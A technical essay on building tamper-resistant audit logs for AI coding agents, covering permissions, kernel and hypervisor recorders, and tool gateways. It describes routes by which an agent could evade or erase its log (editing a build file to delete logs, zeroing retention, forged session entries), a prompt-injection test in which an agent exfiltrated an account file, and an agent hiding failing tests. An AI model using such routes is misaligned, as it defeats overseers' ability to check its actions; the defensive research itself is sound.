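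Every agent needs its own identity. Saltzer and Schroeder define a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and therefore as its unit of accountability. Li and colleagues point out that coding agents usually have no principal of their own and act with the full authority of the user who started them. In the constructed email case from the first section, Zhao and colleagues could not attribute the fourth email because the gateway showed only a shared account. They recommend that the gateway also record which client program sent each message. Subagents should have separate identities for the same reason. The infrastructure must attach these identities to the log entries, because another agent can imitate a name that appears only in the text of a message.

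Finally, the recorder must store any text from the agent, including commands, file names and stated reasons, as data. If the recorder copies this text without marking where it begins and ends, a line break in a file name could make one entry look like two. Text that breaks the log's format can also hide an entry from readers. Jing found that the program reading the log skipped malformed lines without a warning, and added a separate check to count them.

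The danger is greater when a language model reads the log, because the model may treat text in an entry as an instruction. Li and colleagues note that a model used as a permission monitor receives text that the agent controls. Encoding the text keeps entries separate but cannot guarantee that a model will ignore their contents. Ordinary code should therefore apply simple rules for the most important checks, and a model reviewing the log should not be able to change it. The audit log should also be separate from the file that a harness uses to resume a session, because all three coding agents accepted a forged entry in that file as a message from the user.

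### Who holds which rights

The table below states these conditions as rights over the log. The *administrator* manages the recorder and the log store, and the *auditor* checks the agent's work against the log.

| | Append | Read | Alter | Delete | Configure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harness | Only to its own separate log | Only its own log | No | No | No |
| Recorder | Yes | No | No | No | No |
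| Log store | Only entries received from the recorder | Only to answer permitted requests | No | Only after the retention period | No |
| Administrator | No | Only when a repair requires it | No | No | Yes, with a second person's approval |
| Auditor | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The agent has no permission to append to the log, even though its actions cause most of the entries. If it could write to the log directly, it could add events that never happened or hide a real one among thousands of false ones. It also has no permission to read the log, because it could learn which actions go unrecorded and might see other users' data. A harness that needs the session history can keep its own copy.

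Altering and deleting need separate columns because systems often control them separately. On Linux, for example, permission to delete a file comes from the folder that contains it, so a program that cannot alter a log file may still be able to delete it.

Somebody has to be able to delete old entries, since storage costs money and logs often contain personal data. In the table, the log store deletes them automatically after a fixed period. The administrator could cause a deletion indirectly by shortening that period, so changing the settings needs a second person. The log store should record each change where the administrator cannot remove it.

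### The transitive test

An agent with no direct rights over a log may still be able to reach it through other accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. The answer depends on more than whether O'Hara has access now, because he might be able to change the list of people who have access, or change who may edit that list, and so on.

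The same reasoning gives a test for an agent's log. A reviewer lists every identity in the system, including people, programs and the service accounts that programs use. The reviewer then draws an arrow from one identity to another whenever the first can act as the second or control what it does, for example by holding its password, editing its code or changing its permissions. The log is not independent if the agent, or any identity that a chain of arrows reaches from the agent, can alter, delete or configure the log or its recorder.

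Approvals can also create arrows. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can get around a separation of duties by approving each other's requests. If a second agent must approve changes to the recorder, and the first agent can control what the second reads, a cautious reviewer would draw an arrow between them.

Suppose the coding agent in the running example can also submit changes to the project's code repository. A build server runs whatever build file it finds there, using a service account called "build". An administrator once gave this account permission to delete old logs so that a nightly job could free up disk space. The agent can therefore delete the log by editing the build file, which the server will run as "build". A reviewer who checks only the agent's own permissions would miss this. Because "build" deletes files every night, the agent's deletion would look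 like routine cleaning in the log store's access history.

To fix this, the administrator removes the "build" account's rights over the log store and lets the store delete expired entries itself. On running the test again, the administrator finds another chain. The retention period is set in a configuration file in a repository that the agent can also edit, and a deployment account applies every change automatically. The agent could therefore make the store delete the log by setting the period to zero days. The administrator moves the file to a repository that neither the agent nor the "build" account can edit, and requires a second person to approve changes. On the third run, the administrator finds no chain from the agent to the log. A shared credential was also involved in an incident at OpenAI, described in a later section.

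A computer can easily follow the arrows, but listing them all is difficult because permissions are spread across many systems and change often. For instance, a backup account that can restore an old copy of the log can erase recent entries by doing so. The test has to be rerun each time a new permission is granted.

The test covers permissions that somebody has granted, but an agent might also exploit a software flaw to escape its sandbox. Organisations often look for such flaws by hiring people to attack the system. Anderson warned that if the attackers fail, the system's security is still unknown. He also listed what the reference monitor depends on, including reliable identification of users, physical security and working hardware. A recorder depends on these too.

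### When the operator controls the log

The company that runs an agent may fully control a log that the agent cannot touch, and could edit the log after an incident or refuse to hand it over. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the audited party as the agent together with the team that runs it. A reviewer can check whether a log is independent of the operator by repeating the transitive test, starting from the operator's staff.

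Current guidance on log tampering often covers only tampering by the agent. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence calls for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build the logging and deployers to configure its protection. This division is practical, but the deployer may have the most to lose from an accurate log after an incident.

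The easiest remedy is *split administration*, in which one team runs the agents and another keeps the log. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *separation of privilege* recommends mechanisms that need two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat them. In the constructed email case, the company's identity team exports the record of approvals and its IT department exports the record of deliveries. The team that runs the agent would need help from both to make a false account match the two records.

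Splitting administration between two teams requires extra staff and slows urgent repairs, and a small company may not have a second team. Both teams also answer to the same management, which could order them to change or withhold the log. The arrangement therefore protects better against a careless or dishonest employee than against a decision by the company.

*Outside custody* addresses that weakness by sending a copy of each entry to another organisation as soon as the recorder writes it. The operator cannot edit that copy, or withhold it if the contract gives customers or investigators direct access. But the custodian receives only what the operator's systems send, so an operator that bypasses the recorder can still keep an action out of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that lets outsiders verify a log without trusting the operator, but it explicitly excludes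 completeness from its goals.

The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. A full log may contain customer data, task details and access credentials, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Encryption reduces this risk, but an operator who alone holds the keys can make the log unreadable to others. A simpler alternative is to give the custodian only a short cryptographic fingerprint of the log at regular intervals. The custodian can then detect later edits but cannot restore missing entries.

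A *third-party auditor* adds outside judgement, but this helps little without independent records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades audits by who conducts them, which model the auditor uses and what evidence the auditor sees. In its mathematical model, an internal audit that uses the provider's logs and the same family of models as the audited agent detects nothing in the worst case. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real audits. An outside auditor who sees only the log entries the operator selects would have a similar problem. The auditor needs direct access to the log and to at least one record from another source. Audits also cost money and usually take place long after the event, when the evidence may already have been deleted if logs are kept only briefly.

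These arrangements work best together, but few operators could afford all of them for every action. *Who Audits Whom* recommends reserving the strongest protection for the records that an audit will depend on. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving each type of consequential action a named second writer, who keeps only the fields needed to check it. For a payment, an outside custodian might store the amount, the recipient, the time and the agent's identity, while the operator keeps the full transcript. Routine file reads could remain under split administration. This reduces cost and privacy risk, but the operator has to decide in advance which actions matter, and an incident may begin with one that seemed harmless.

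### The cost to availability

If an agent must stop when its recorder fails, the recorder's downtime adds to the agent's own. Suppose the agent service and the recorder each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Both will be working about 99.8% of the time, so expected downtime rises from roughly 9 hours a year to 17.5. Saltzer and Schroeder count preventing authorised use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and changes. An attacker who cannot alter the log might still overload it and stop every agent that depends on it. Jing identified a smaller version of this risk in his own system, where requests that search for very old entries could slow it down.

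Letting agents continue without a log creates a worse problem, however, because anyone who can make the recorder fail, for example by filling a disk or overloading a server, can then act unrecorded. This includes the agent, which may cause such a failure by accident during ordinary work. The log would also be missing entries from the period when something was already going wrong.

Operators can reduce the downtime without giving up the log. The recorder can save entries on a local disk under its own account and forward them when the log store is back up. An outage then stops the agents only if the local disk fills up. The risk is that entries waiting on the disk will disappear if someone destroys the machine or gains control of it. An operator might accept this risk for edits to a test project but require the log store to confirm the entry before a payment. An agent could read a public web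 page even without a log, provided the request cannot also carry data out.

For some agents, a refusal could do more harm than a missing entry. If an agent helps keep a hospital's systems running, stopping it during a logging failure might endanger patients. The operator could let a named person authorise a time-limited exception, recorded in a separate system. Under Anderson's rule about suspended checks, any program that runs while the mechanism is off becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. The agent must therefore have no way to trigger or extend the exception, and the transitive test should include the account that can.

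## Recording beneath the sandbox

A recorder that meets these conditions can run in the operating system or virtual machine beneath the agent's sandbox. A program must make a *system call* to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. This applies to every program the agent starts, including scripts it writes during the session and any programs those scripts start. A recorder at this level can therefore log activity that the harness does not detect.

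### From system call to log entry

The harness runs a test program such as pytest by starting a process inside the sandbox, as *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes. On Linux, this usually takes two system calls. The first, *fork*, copies the calling process, and the second, *exec*, replaces the copy with the new program. That program makes further system calls to read and write files or open connections, then exits with a code.

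A recorder can log a call when it enters the kernel, when it returns, or both. The entry event contains the arguments, such as the program's path and options, and the return event contains the result. In an example from pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025), the documentation of a monitoring interface for sandboxes, a shell forks process 110, which executes `/bin/sleep` with the argument 5. Five seconds later, another event records the end of the pause.

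Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that the kernel may refuse a call after the recorder has logged its start, so a history of what happened also needs the call's result. In the running example, a firewall might have blocked the connection to the second host even if the recorder had logged its start. Refused calls are still worth logging because they show what a program attempted.

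With both kinds of event, the log for the running example might contain these entries:

| Event | Details |
|---|---|
| Process start | Build script |
| Process start | Download program, started by the build script |
| Connection | Address of the second host; succeeded |
| File write | The downloaded file |
| Process start | Test program, with an option that excludes three test files |
| File write | Results file: 180 tests, all passed |
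| Process exit | Test program, code 0 (success) |

The log contains the figure of 180 tests only if the recorder keeps the data that programs write. Many setups log only that a write happened, because the data takes up space and slows the recorder down. The kernel doesn't count tests. If all 180 run in one process, it handles a single process start, and the number comes from text that the test program wrote. The log proves that the program wrote this text, but an agent could have altered the program to write any number.

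None of these events shows why the command excluded three files. The developer might have asked the agent to skip slow tests, the tests might have needed a database that the sandbox lacked, or the agent might have dropped them because they failed. In each case the log would contain the same process start with the same option. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example of this semantic gap, in which a system monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

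Earlier events can narrow the possibilities. If the log showed a previous run of just those three files that ended with a failure code, an investigator could conclude that the exclusion came after the failures, but not whether the agent meant to hide them.

Some actions also leave little trace at this level. A call to a tool on another company's server appears only as a connection, so a tool gateway has to record its details. The kernel handles encrypted web traffic without access to its contents, but a network proxy may be able to log them.

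### Choosing a position for the recorder

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a trade-off that also applies to agents. Monitoring software inside a computer can observe its programs very well but is easy to attack, while a monitor on the network is harder to attack but observes the programs poorly. The table lists four positions for a recorder on the machine itself. A *hypervisor* is the software that runs virtual machines.

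| Position | What it can observe | What the agent would have to control to falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the container | Programs and files in the container | The recorder's account, or the container's administrator account |
| Host kernel | Processes, files and connections in every container on the machine | The host's kernel or administrator account |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | System calls by programs in the sandbox | The user-space kernel for new events; the process that stores them for old ones |
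| Hypervisor | The virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices | The hypervisor or the machine it runs on |

### Inside the container

A recorder inside the container needs no access to the host, which some hosted services do not offer. It can use *ptrace*, a Linux feature that lets one process follow another's system calls. Houssel and colleagues consider ptrace inefficient because the processor must switch back and forth between kernel and recorder. Ptrace also misses lower-level events such as network packets, and other programs in the container may be able to interfere with it.

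### In the host kernel

Containers share the host machine's kernel, so the host's operator can log a container's system calls without installing anything inside it. Linux has a built-in audit subsystem for this, and a program called auditd collects the events. According to Houssel and colleagues, the subsystem was designed for debugging and targeted audits, and it works less well for continuously recording a whole system.

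Most recent recorders use *eBPF*, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. Before accepting a program, the kernel must verify, among other things, that it will finish and use memory safely. The kernel then runs the program whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process start. Houssel and colleagues compared five ways of capturing kernel events and judged eBPF the most promising.

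They also measured its overhead on a 24-core machine, with workloads of 50,000 web connections, 50,000 file writes and 50,000 program starts. The design with the least overhead recorded a single container and attached to the points where the kernel's security modules decide whether to allow an operation. It increased processor time by 0.69% for connections, 7.89% for file writes and 0.45% for program starts.

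This design is also more accurate. A recorder that reads a call's arguments on entry may log a different file name from the one the kernel uses, because the program's memory can change in between. By the time the security modules make their decision, the kernel has copied the arguments into its own memory. However, Houssel and colleagues cite earlier research that found several kinds of data transfer with no such decision point, and Linux has since added decision points for only some of them.

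The record stays independent as long as the agent has no control over the kernel. By default, only privileged users can load eBPF programs. But if an operator gives the agent's container administrative rights over the host, the agent may be able to stop the recorder. A kernel flaw could also let the agent do this, because the same kernel carries out the agent's calls and records them.

### In a user-space kernel

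gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, puts another layer between the agent and the host. A component called the Sentry handles the sandboxed programs' system calls in an ordinary process, so it acts as their kernel without having the host kernel's privileges. It still receives file names and program arguments in a readable form.

This extra layer can prevent a recorder in the host kernel from observing programs in the sandbox. InfoQ (2022) reported that versions of Falco, an open-source security monitor, before 0.32.1 could not observe programs in gVisor, because gVisor intercepted their calls before they reached the host kernel. An operator who moved agents to gVisor for better isolation could therefore have lost Falco's log of their actions. Engineers at Google and the security company Sysdig solved this by passing gVisor's events to Falco. According to Falco's documentation, the Sentry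 now handles each call as usual and also sends Falco a message about it.

gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* states that events are available for all system calls and go to a process isolated from the sandbox. The settings determine how useful the log is. Recording from the moment the sandbox starts guarantees that no early events are missing. The container normally refuses to start if it cannot reach the outside process, but one setting overrides this. Even the time and the process number are optional fields that an operator has to switch on.

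Most of the known overhead comes from the sandbox itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would barely notice the connection delay. An agent that spends most of its time compiling software might slow down much more.

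### In the hypervisor

In 2002, system logs usually depended on the operating system they described, so an intruder who took over that system could delete or forge entries. ReVirt, a research system from that year, ran the whole operating system in a virtual machine and kept the log beneath it. It also saved every unpredictable input, such as network messages and the exact timing of interrupts, so that an investigator could replay the machine's execution instruction by instruction. Logging added up to 8% to running time on 2002 hardware, in addition to the slowdown from the virtual machine itself.

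A year later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum introduced *virtual machine introspection*, examining a virtual machine from outside to find out what its software is doing. It relies on three properties of a hypervisor: software in the virtual machine cannot alter it, it can read the machine's entire state, and it can intercept certain operations. Hypervisors can also be small, which helps to meet Anderson's size requirement; Garfinkel and Rosenblum mention two with about 30,000 lines of code each. If the recorder crashes, the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine until the recorder restarts, so the recorder can fail closed.

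*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) distinguishes recorders that read the machine's state at fixed intervals from those that respond to events inside it. Reading at intervals can miss a program that starts and ends between two readings. Responding to events avoids this gap but requires specifying which events to intercept.

The hypervisor has access to memory pages and processor registers, not to files and processes. To list the running programs, the recorder must know how the operating system inside the virtual machine arranges its data. According to *RealmEye* (2026), research on introspection has centred on this problem, which the field also calls the semantic gap. This gap is one level below the one in the running example, because the recorder must identify a process start from raw bytes before anyone can ask what the process was for. An agent that took over the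 operating system inside the virtual machine could rearrange this data and mislead the recorder, but it could not alter entries already in the log.

A *confidential virtual machine* runs on newer hardware that prevents the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine's memory, so that customers do not have to trust the company that hosts their data. *RealmEye* notes that conventional introspection fails on these machines. An earlier system, 00SEVen, works around this on AMD processors by placing the monitoring program inside the virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the operating system.

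### Recorders built for agents

AgentSight tries to narrow the semantic gap by recording an agent's system events together with the messages it exchanges with the model. Some of its eBPF programs log process starts, file openings and connections. Another attaches to the agent's encryption library and copies the messages in unencrypted form.

AgentSight then links the two streams by checking whether the event belongs to a process descended from the agent, whether it happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model, and whether a file name, web address or command from the reply appears in the system call. A second language model searches the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

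In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. This shows the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, so the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown.

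The links are also inferences, since an event that happens soon after a reply may have another cause. In the running example, AgentSight could connect the excluded tests to the reply that contained the command, but any reason the agent gave in that reply would still be a self-report.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, reading a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a repository 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. These figures are rough because a model's response time can vary between runs, and three runs are too few to average this out.

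*Agent-Warden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), addresses a different problem, which is that an agent's work may continue in a process the agent did not start. If the file from the second host stays on the disk and another service on the machine reads it after the session, a recorder that follows only the agent's descendants would miss the connection. Agent-Warden marks the agent's process, and the mark passes to any process that a marked process starts, any regular file it writes, and any process that reads a marked file.

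Cui and colleagues tested this with a scripted task in which an unrelated program read a file that the agent had written and renamed. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs across two versions of the recorder and two types of processor. Langfuse, a tool that logs events from within agent applications, did not link the later read to the agent. The researchers designed the task to produce this chain, so the result confirms that the rules work but provides little evidence of accuracy in ordinary use.

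Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time in a separate test that repeated process starts and file operations 1,000 times. It can mark too much, because a parent process receives the mark when a marked child ends, whether or not the parent uses the child's output. File marks can also disappear when memory runs low or the machine restarts. Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections, so it would show what happened to the downloaded file but not where the file came from.

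*ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules on agents at the operating-system level, with overhead that depends on the workload. With 32 rules active, the overhead was 1.9% for a replay of 68 tool actions and 6.5% for compiling the Linux kernel. The agent spent much of its time waiting 2 to 10 seconds per turn for the model, while compilation continuously started processes and accessed files. None of the actions broke a rule, so these figures exclude the overhead of responding to violations.

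### Lost events and data volume

A kernel recorder can lose events even when its average overhead is low. It usually writes events to a *buffer*, a limited area of memory, and another program reads them from there and stores them. If events arrive faster than that program can read them, the buffer fills up, and the recorder must either discard events or make the monitored programs wait. According to *WOOTdroid* (2026), a common Linux tracing method overwrites the oldest events without warning.

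*Ellipsis* (2022) tested the Linux audit subsystem on drone control software, which repeats its main task many times a second. The subsystem lost events at every rate tested above 100 repetitions a second, even with a buffer size of 50,000. Houssel and colleagues found even greater losses in four research systems that turn kernel events into a graph of causes and effects. These systems lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. A fifth system, eAudit, lost none. It writes a simple stream of system calls without building a graph and uses a separate buffer for each processor core.

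These benchmarks generated events almost without pause, so the log would normally miss far fewer events from an agent that pauses to wait for a model. But large builds and test suites also start many processes in quick succession. In the running example, the download happened during the build, when the risk of losing an event would be relatively high. Without that event, the log would seem to support the claim that the agent contacted only the package index.

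A recorder can lose events, so it should count the ones it loses, and an investigator should check that count before treating a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened. gVisor keeps such a count. If the process that receives events outside the sandbox doesn't respond, gVisor retries a set number of times and then discards the event. Many retries can significantly delay the application, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev. The agent keeps running after an event is discarded, so an operator who needs a complete log would have to stop the agent when the count rises.

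The volume of data is a related problem. In the test by Houssel and colleagues, eAudit produced 4.1 million entries over 50,000 runs of a program that prints a line of text, or about 82 per run. Filtering reduces the volume, and filtering early uses less processor time. When two containers ran the same workload of starting programs but only one was of interest, attaching the recorder to that container added 0.45% to processor time. Checking every event inside the kernel added 0.85%, and storing everything to filter later added 1.66% and doubled the volume.

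A drawback of early filtering is that excluded events can't be recovered. For example, if the recorder covers only the agent's container, the log will omit what a service elsewhere on the machine does with the agent's files.

### Snapshots before and after a session

If logging every event would add too much overhead, an operator can compare the file system before and after a session. Houssel and colleagues describe a system called Artisan, which takes periodic snapshots and infers what caused the differences between them. This adds less overhead than intercepting each system call. With a virtual machine, the hypervisor can also save the contents of memory, so an investigator could examine programs that were still running at the end of the session.

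File snapshots miss anything that left no difference on the disk, such as a temporary file that a program created and deleted between two snapshots. They also omit finished processes and network connections. Taking snapshots more often reduces the first problem but cannot eliminate it.

In the running example, the comparison would show the upgraded library, the results file with its 180 tests and, if the build script had kept it, the file from the second host. It would not show where that file came from. Nor would it show that the test command excluded three files, because the exclusion option appeared only on the command line.

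Snapshots work better for claims about the final state of the files. If an agent reports that it changed only the library's version number, comparing snapshots from outside the sandbox can test this directly, without reconstructing the result from thousands of write events. The comparison can also expose gaps in an event log, such as when a file changed during the session but the log contains no write to it.

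## Recording at the tool gateway

When an agent calls a tool on another company's server, a kernel log usually records little more than an encrypted connection. A tool gateway sits at one end of that connection, so it receives the call in readable form, including the tool's name and arguments. It can also refuse the call and store the passwords and keys that the agent would otherwise need.

### The protocol between agents and tools

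The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides a common interface to tools, without which a gateway would need separate code for each one. The harness contains a *client*, and each tool provider runs a *server*. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the model selects a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request, and the server returns a result for the client to pass to the model. A gateway acts as a server to the agent's client and as a client to the real servers, so it can log calls to a calendar, a database and a code-hosting service in the same format.

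The protocol provides little of the information an auditor needs. TinyFish, an AI company, points out that a call carries a name, arguments and a result, but nothing about who authorised it or whether it can be reversed. The specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit, but the client is part of the harness, so its log has the same weaknesses as any other harness record.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed what a gateway can log. Previously, a client could open a session that later requests relied on. Now, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request is independent and includes the client's name, version and capabilities. Two headers also identify the method and the tool, so a gateway can route or refuse a call without reading the request body.

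A gateway should not build its log from those headers alone. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, a paper on running MCP in large organisations, Nwodo and Garg (2026) call them client-supplied routing hints. A header could name a harmless search while the body contains a deletion request. Under Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree, and Nwodo and Garg advise treating any mismatch as a security event. The client's name is also unreliable evidence of identity, because any program can supply any name.

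### One call, step by step

Suppose that the agent in the running example has finished the upgrade and submits its change to a code-hosting service. The call goes through a gateway in eight steps:

1. The model writes a tool call. The client sends it to the gateway with the project, the branch, a description of the change, and a token that identifies the agent.
2. The gateway authenticates the caller. It checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and is meant for this gateway, and it looks up which agent the token belongs to and which developer the agent works for.
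3. The gateway compares the call with its policy. This agent may submit changes to this project but may not merge them, so the gateway allows the call. It could also have refused it or held it until a person decided.
4. The gateway stores a first log entry with the caller, the call and the decision, and forwards nothing until the entry is safe.
5. The gateway takes the code-hosting service's credential from its own store and adds it to the outgoing request.
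6. The service checks the credential and creates the proposed change.
7. The service replies with a status and the number of the new change.
8. The gateway stores a second entry with the status, the reply and the time, under the same identifier as the first. It then passes the reply to the agent.

A refused call stops at the third step, so the tool server never receives it and cannot log it. Nwodo and Garg therefore want the gateway to record its own refusals, which they say are often the most security-relevant events. In the running example, the developer might care more about a refused attempt to merge the change than about the successful submission.

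If the connection to the service fails, the log may hold a first entry without a second, and the outcome is then unknown. Counting entries can also overstate the number of actions. Under the July revision, a server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail returns a request for input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. The log then contains two requests for one action, and an investigator can recognize this only if the gateway recorded the first result as a request for input.

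### Credentials that the agent never holds

The fifth step, *credential injection*, protects the credential and also helps keep the gateway's record complete. An agent that held the code-hosting credential could contact the service directly, and the gateway would not record the request. *MCP Token Security*, an article by the vendor Obot, gives the example of a client that holds a token for HubSpot, a customer database service, and can use it to call HubSpot's own interface, outside the audit log. If only the gateway holds the credential, the service will accept the agent's requests only when they go through the gateway.

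The protocol's rules support this arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* require a server to accept only tokens meant for itself. A server that calls another service uses a separate token, obtained from that service. An earlier text, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), forbids servers from passing a client's token straight through, partly because the server may then be unable to tell its clients apart, which confuses the audit trail.

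Credential injection fails if the agent can find another credential. A developer's laptop often holds saved logins for the same service, and an agent that runs with the developer's rights can use them, so the operator has to keep such logins out of the sandbox. The gateway also becomes a more attractive target, because whoever takes it over gets every credential in its store and control of new log entries.

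If the gateway uses one account for all agents, the service's log doesn't show which agent made each call, as in the constructed email case. Nwodo and Garg call such a shared credential the most damaging pattern in these systems because it makes every other control unenforceable. A separate credential for each user or agent lets an investigator compare the gateway's log with the service's for each caller.

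### What an entry should contain

The table below combines Nwodo and Garg's minimum audit record with several fields useful for reconstructing a call. A later section covers proposed standard formats.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Call identifier | Links the two entries for one call and exposes a call with no recorded outcome |
| Chain of callers | Identifies the user, the agent and any program between them; a single "actor" field would lose on whose behalf the agent acted |
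| Server, method and tool | Identifies the operation, and lets the gateway's log be compared with the tool's |
| Version of the tool's definition | A provider can change what a tool does without changing its name |
| Arguments | Distinguish a payment of 10 dollars from one of 10,000 |
| Handles, with the result of each ownership check | Distinguish proper use of a shopping basket or browser session from use by a caller with no right to it |
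| Decision, rule and policy version | Explain why the gateway allowed the call, even if the policy has changed since |
| Data touched, and its version | Identifies the records that the agent read or changed |
| Start and end times from the gateway's clock | Put calls in order and help match them with kernel events |
| Result status and fingerprint of the output | Record the reported outcome and allow a check of any later copy of the output |
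| Trace identifier | Links the entry to those of other services that worked on the same task |

A *handle* is an identifier that one call returns and a later call uses, such as a shopping basket's number. The July revision recommends replacing hidden session state with handles, which are visible in a call's arguments. Nwodo and Garg warn that a server must still check who may use each handle.

Developers use *traces* to follow a request through several programs. A trace identifier can help an investigator find related audit entries, but the trace can't replace those entries because monitoring systems typically keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time.

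Arguments and outputs are the hardest to record because they can contain private data. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a paper on auditing tool calls, says that deployments need access control, data minimisation and limits on retention for this reason. A gateway can remove known kinds of sensitive data, such as card numbers, before it writes the entry.

The gateway can also store a fingerprint of a document instead of its text. Anyone who has the original can confirm that the agent sent exactly that document. If all copies are gone, the action is, in Nian and colleagues' terms, covered but not recoverable. A fingerprint gives weak privacy for short or predictable values, because a reader can compute the fingerprint of every likely value and look for a match.

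If a gateway adds a field for the agent's stated reason, the log should label that field as a self-report.

### Aegis

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes an open-source system with two parts, a small library and a gateway. The library patches the software that connects an agent program to its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call to the gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, searches it for 22 dangerous patterns, such as commands that delete database tables, and applies the operator's policies. It then returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to decide.

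Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 48 attacks they had collected, and it blocked all of them. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled an attack. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the seconds a model often takes to reply. None of the tests checked whether the log is complete or accurate.

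The gateway decides whether to allow a tool call, but the call then runs in the agent's own program, so a log entry marked "allow" shows that the agent had permission to act but doesn't by itself show that the call ran. The library shares the weakness of AgentTrace's wrappers because it runs in the agent's own process. Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass the library, such as direct calls from outside the patched client, so the subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", holds only for calls that the library intercepts.

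A system that signs its log entries should cover every field an auditor will rely on. Aegis signs its entries and links them in a hash chain. In the code that Yuan and colleagues print, each hash covers the entry's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not a separate field for the decision. If a deployed version worked the same way, somebody with access to the database could change "block" to "allow" and the chain would still verify.

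### The claim of a complete trail in Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) puts the gateway directly on the path to the tools. The gateway holds a signed statement of what the agent may do in the session, and it allows a call only if six conditions are met. Most of them concern authority, such as whether the call combines with earlier ones into something forbidden. An agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to send email, but not to do both in one session. The fifth condition concerns the log, and requires the gateway to refuse the call if it cannot reach the evidence store.

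Muruaga argues that the resulting trail is both tamper-evident and complete, meaning that "no executed action lacks evidence". The argument is short. The gateway commits an entry before each action, and nobody can remove entries from the store, so every executed action must have one. Each step depends on an assumption that Muruaga states elsewhere in the paper or leaves to the implementation:

- Every tool call passes through the gateway. The design requires this, but the gateway cannot enforce it against an agent with another route to the tool.
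- The evidence store is trustworthy. Muruaga places it in the trusted computing base and assumes that an attacker cannot compromise it, so the tests say nothing about an operator who edits it.
- Nobody cuts off the end of the log. Muruaga acknowledges that the hash chain alone cannot reveal such a cut, and recommends regularly publishing the latest fingerprint in addition to using an append-only store.
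- The entry is safely stored before the action begins. The fifth condition, as Muruaga words it, checks only that the store is reachable. A store could answer that check and fail a moment later, so the gateway must also wait for confirmation of the write.

Under these assumptions, the guarantee covers calls that the gateway admits but not calls it refuses. It also doesn't cover the results of admitted calls, because each entry is written before the call runs.

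The paper reports 3,154 test cases, some of which share underlying tasks. The cases include 1,054 from InjecAgent and 400 from Agent Security Bench, two public collections of attacks on agents. The gateway blocked all 544 InjecAgent cases that tried to steal data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with live models, it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

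Few of these cases test the recording. In one attack, the agent tries to act while the evidence store is down, and the gateway refuses. The store is also unavailable or fails mid-session in some of a set of 99 scenarios with chains of agents, all of which ended as expected. Muruaga notes that the benchmarks are synthetic, that no production data supports the results, and that no outside team designed the adaptive attacks. The gateway's decision took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of timed calls, excluding the time to write to the evidence store. Safe writes slowed Jing's system considerably, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the delay with a durable log.

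The gateway sorts tools into classes, such as "read", "write" and "send to an outside address". In the Agent Security Bench cases, 60 attacks succeeded because the classifier had labelled two kinds of data-export tool as "write". An auditor who searched the logs by class for data leaving the company would have missed these attacks. Each log entry should therefore contain the tool's actual name and arguments as well as any label the gateway assigns.

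### Receipts from the tool or the receiving service

A gateway can record that it forwarded a request and received a reply, but it cannot observe what the service did in between. A *receipt* is a signed record of one call, and its value depends on who signs it.

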